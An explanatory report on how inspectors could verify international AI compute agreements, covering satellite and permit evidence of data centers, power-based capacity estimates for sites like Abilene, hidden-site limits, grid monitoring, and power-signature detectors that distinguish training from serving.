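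Satellite images can also show when a building starts operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows the Chinese site from land clearing in October 2023. Epoch judged that the first building was running by June 2025 because some of its cooling fans had colored smears around them. A satellite records each color at a slightly different moment, so moving blades leave colored smears. Later clues included water vapor above the cooling towers, parked cars and a local government notice that another building had passed its completion checks. By August 2026, Epoch's estimate of the site's capacity had risen from 19,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

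Satellites are of limited use for detecting data centers by their heat. The thermal images Epoch sometimes uses come from drones. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) explains that the satellites best at measuring sea temperature have coarse resolution, while a new commercial satellite that can distinguish objects 3.5 meters across lacks the infrared channels needed for accurate readings. Satellites have tracked warm water from a 5,900 MW Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometers, but that plant releases its heat at one point on the surface, and an underwater data center would release far less heat, at depth.

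Paperwork can reveal a project before construction is visible. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Crusoe applied to Texas for a permit to build a 360 MW power plant at Abilene five months before the public announcement of Stargate. Crusoe had also ordered ten gas turbines by then. Permits are less useful where local governments don't publish them, and plans change after a company files them. Company announcements can also mislead. The Federation of American Scientists found inconsistencies between company announcements and images of a site in the United Arab Emirates and of xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis.

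Suppliers' records could also help inspectors find hidden data centers, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) suggests. This should work best for heavy equipment. A manufacturer that builds a large transformer to order knows about the site years before delivery, and a network company knows who asked for a new long-distance fiber route. But a 10 MW site built to Challa and colleagues' plan would need only four small transformers, which would hardly stand out among a manufacturer's other orders.

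### From fans to megawatts

Epoch estimates a site's power mainly from its cooling equipment:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead exists because the cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, which its model converts to 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit for the same building works out to 211.7 MW.

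Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, its cooling model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch had tuned the model partly on those figures, so errors at a new site may be larger. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that actual cooling capacity could be half or double the estimate, though Epoch hasn't seen an error that large in practice.

Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause large errors in power estimates. Epoch initially mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of chips.

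Epoch AI said its database of 86 sites covered 44% of the world's AI computing capacity in September 2026. By late November the database had 96 sites with a combined facility power of 19.6 GW, and on December 3 Epoch put its coverage at 46%. The share rose only two percentage points partly because the world's total was also growing. Epoch also warns that many sites below 100 MW, which it is less likely to hear about, could add up to a significant amount.

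### What the Abilene site could compute

An inspector who knows a site's power can estimate the most computation it could do:

computation = (site power ÷ power per chip) × speed per chip × share of peak speed × time

OpenAI's campus at Abilene is a good test because its owners have published some of the figures. The table covers 100 days and assumes one training run uses the whole campus.

| | Likely value | Upper bound |
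|---|---|---|
| Power of the whole site | 1,176 MW | 1,520 MW |
| Power per GPU, cooling included | 2.93 kW | 2.5 kW |
| Number of GPUs | 402,000 | 608,000 |
| Peak operations per second, per GPU | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Share of peak speed | 40% | 100% |
| Operations in 100 days | 7 × 10²⁷ | 2.6 × 10²⁸ |

The site has eight buildings. Epoch found six estimates of the power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. The likely value uses 147 MW and the upper bound uses 190 MW.

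Each GPU draws up to 1.2 kW, so at Epoch's ratio of 2.44 watts of site power per GPU watt, it needs up to 2.93 kW of site power. The upper bound assumes more efficient cooling, like Google's or Amazon's, so the same power supports more chips. The speed is for 8-bit arithmetic, and 16-bit arithmetic would give about half as many operations.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses the 40% figure for training. Chips cannot exceed their peak speed, and they rarely reach it because they spend time waiting for data and for one another.

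The likely count is close to the 50,000 GPUs that Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates for a finished building. The power figure also has independent support. Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors in September that six buildings had 618 MW of IT power, or 103 MW each, which matches Epoch's assumption. Inspectors would have no such published figure for a secret site.

The upper bound is nearly four times the likely value. Most of that gap comes from uncertainty about the share of peak speed the chips reach, which satellites can't observe, so sharper images would narrow the range only a little. The range would be even wider for an inspector who didn't know the type of chip. For example, Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power, while Abilene has 1,019,000 on 824 MW, which is 2.6 times as much per megawatt.

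Four published proposals for international agreements would cap the computation in a training run, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At its likely speed, Abilene would pass the lowest cap in about 20 minutes and the highest in two weeks, so its power use can't show that it is complying with any of them. Power use is more informative for small sites. A 15 MW site with the same chips could not reach 10²⁷ operations even if it ran at peak speed all year.

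### What the power figure leaves out

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number and type of chips in a building. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that images can't show the chips but thinks inspectors can use them to check construction and roughly estimate capacity. The Abilene example supports the federation's view, as long as inspectors have other evidence about the chips.

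Neither an electricity bill nor a capacity estimate shows whether chips are training models or serving users. A capacity estimate also doesn't show which model the chips are running, and Epoch often can't find out which company is using a site, because AI companies rent chips from cloud companies on secret terms.

The distinction between training and serving may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that models now gain ability from extra computation while they answer, and from adaptation after the main training run. An agreement that capped only training would leave some of that gain unrestricted.

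A developer could also divide one run among several sites that each look too small to matter. Adding up the capacity of every known site would give an upper bound on the total, but that bound would be far too high to show that nobody had broken a limit.

### How large a hidden site could be

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A building of that size typically has a large cooling plant that looks out of place beside it. A 1 MW data center can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a 100 kW one fits in a shipping container.

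The 10 MW figure comes from a single experiment, in which an image classifier found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. That is little evidence for a precise limit, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the data centers in the sample weren't concealed. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could confidently rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

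A site at the top of that range would draw about 115 MW if its chips were as efficient as Abilene's. At 40% of peak speed, it would reach 10²⁷ operations in about five months. A government that cheated this way could train a very large model, but about ten times more slowly than the owner of the Abilene campus.

Inspectors can also use sales records to put an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. That limit is very loose, because a million chips would be enough for a hidden cluster about as large as Abilene. Governments could tighten it by tracking every new chip from the factory, since inspectors would then need to search only for chips made before the agreement.

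### Searching the grid for small sites

Parshall looked at the opposite extreme, a training run spread over many tiny sites in the United States. The smallest site has 16 H100s, the most that a draft treaty from MIRI would allow without registration. With cooling, those chips draw about 26 kW around the clock, the same as 20 homes. Few businesses have such a steady load. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, only six had a load almost as steady.

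Utilities already find hidden loads of this size. Parshall estimates that in the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year at roughly 4,000 sites. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power recorded by customers' meters, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

An owner who put the chips behind the electricity meter of a larger business would be harder to catch. Parshall assumes that the business would have to use at least five times as much power as the chips, which leaves about 235,000 possible hosts. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 131 of them for two years. By the same sampling formula used for tampered equipment, inspectors would need about 5,400 random visits, or 2,700 a year, for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 131. Parshall's figure is 2,649 a year.

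Smaller runs are harder to catch because they need fewer hosts. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only 13 hosts, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year. That is close to the roughly 30,000 workplace inspections the Occupational Safety and Health Administration makes each year. These counts assume that an inspector always recognizes the hidden chips.

A single site large enough to perform 10²⁷ operations in two years would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 MW of power. Parshall counts only about fifty industrial sites in the country, including refineries, steel mills and chip factories, that could hide such a load.

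The method suits a government looking for private cheats on its own grid, where it can trust the meters. It would do much less to reassure a rival, because a state with a secret program could falsify its utilities' records. Parshall also leaves out power generated off the grid, although nearly half of the American capacity in RAND's estimate would be on the customer's side of the meter. Large gas plants do leave other traces, such as air permits and pipelines. Parshall acknowledges that AI wrote the paper's appendices, so others should check the details before relying on them.

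### Measurements inside the data center

Most proposals combine outside observation with on-site measurements. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six use satellites, five would monitor power consumption to find hidden sites, and five would restrict the speed of network links.

Baker and colleagues suggest that power use could also help distinguish training from serving. The chips in a training run pool their results after every step, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. User requests arrive irregularly and produce no such pattern. Three groups published tests of detectors in 2026.

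| Test | Where it measures | Data | Overall result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | One meter for the whole site | Simulated | At least 96% of training caught | 27% of five-minute periods, 87% of runs after a day |
| Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* | Clamp around a GPU's power cables | 1,610 recordings from one GPU | 97% accuracy | 48 to 88% caught, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
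| Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* | The chip's own sensors | 152 workloads | 98% accuracy | 43% caught |

Readings from a chip's own sensors are the cheapest to collect, but they pass through software that the operator controls and could falsify. An inspector can instead own the measuring device, either a clamp on each GPU or a single meter for the whole site. A site like Abilene would need hundreds of thousands of clamps, so the site meter is the most practical of the three methods. However, it is the only one that researchers haven't tried on real hardware.

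Kimpson and colleagues set their detector to raise a false alarm in 1% of five-minute periods. An honest site would trigger about three false alarms a day, so they combine the results into one verdict, which wrongly flags about one honest site in a thousand. The most successful disguise varied the amount of work in each training step. In a small experiment, it required 93 to 267% more computation to get an equally good model. It is unknown whether frontier models would need a similar increase in computation.

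The detector picks up regular pulses in a site's power use, which can come from some ways of serving users as well as from training. Batteries can also hide training, because a site that uses them to smooth its power draw for the sake of the grid smooths out the pulses too. The inspector could move the meter to the chips' side of the batteries, but the owner would then have to let the inspector further into the building.

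Inspectors could add up a site's total energy use without needing to find a rhythm in its power draw, but Kimpson and colleagues say the total gives only a loose bound on the amount of computation if the operator is trying to cheat. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that the accounting is especially difficult when a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with ordinary ones.

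None of the three tests measured network traffic, which inspectors could monitor with taps on the links between chips. A simpler option is to keep the links too slow for training. The MIRI draft treats chips as a single cluster if they are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second. Each server in the Korean training campaign had 3,200 gigabits per second of network ports, 128 times as much. Such a limit would rule out conventional training across many servers, but methods like DiLoCo need far less traffic. Parshall found that the limit does little to stop a run divided among small sites, except at the smallest sizes.

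### What inspection gives away

A site's substation and cooling plant reveal its size, but the site also can't run without them, so evidence that reassures a rival could also help the rival plan an attack. Anyone can already buy satellite images of the outside of the largest sites. An inspector would learn things the images can't show, such as the layout of the halls, the type of chips and whether the owner keeps spares that would speed up repairs.

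Some verification methods would require detailed floor plans of data centers. Baker and colleagues, for example, suggest that inspectors check a data center's design for hidden rooms full of chips, as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks the design of nuclear plants. Hendrycks and his co-authors predict that rival governments will sabotage each other's AI projects, and a government that expected this would have good reason to withhold the plans.

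Inspectors could also learn about the models. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments that used a chip's physical emissions to recover a neural network's design and some of its parameters, and others that reconstructed users' text. A state could use the same measurements to check a rival's compliance and to steal its technology, a concrete example of Arnold's worry that monitoring can become espionage.

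One remedy is to take readings less often. Kimpson and colleagues need only two readings a second from a meter outside the halls, compared with ten million a second for the clamp. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their detector worked almost as well with 256 times fewer readings. Neither result shows how much a coarse signal still reveals, so it can't be assumed to reveal nothing.

Inspectors could also stay at the edge of the site. Scher and Thiergart propose joint monitoring of the fence and gates to catch anyone moving chips in or out, which they judge could be ready in less than two years. American inspectors did similar monitoring at the gates of a Soviet, later Russian, missile factory from 1988 to 2009 under two arms treaties. Scher and Thiergart also want cameras inside, aimed mainly at the chips. A gate check would confirm how many chips a site has without exposing its power and cooling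 systems, but it would not show what the chips compute.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe cryptographic proposals that might eventually let a developer prove what a training run did while keeping the details private. Another design would build the check into the chips, which could then prove that they had not performed certain operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this design as still at an early stage.

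Arms control researchers have built prototypes of a device, called an information barrier, that measures a nuclear warhead and displays only a pass or a fail. A power meter could work the same way, with the raw readings locked inside. Both countries would have to trust the device, though, and a false alarm would be hard to settle without revealing the readings.

It is much easier to check that a site is switched off. The MIRI draft would require owners to power down any chips that inspectors couldn't verify, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. A power meter reading close to zero reveals nothing about a model or its users, and satellite images should show that the cooling fans have stopped. Inspectors would still have to check that the chips had no other power source.
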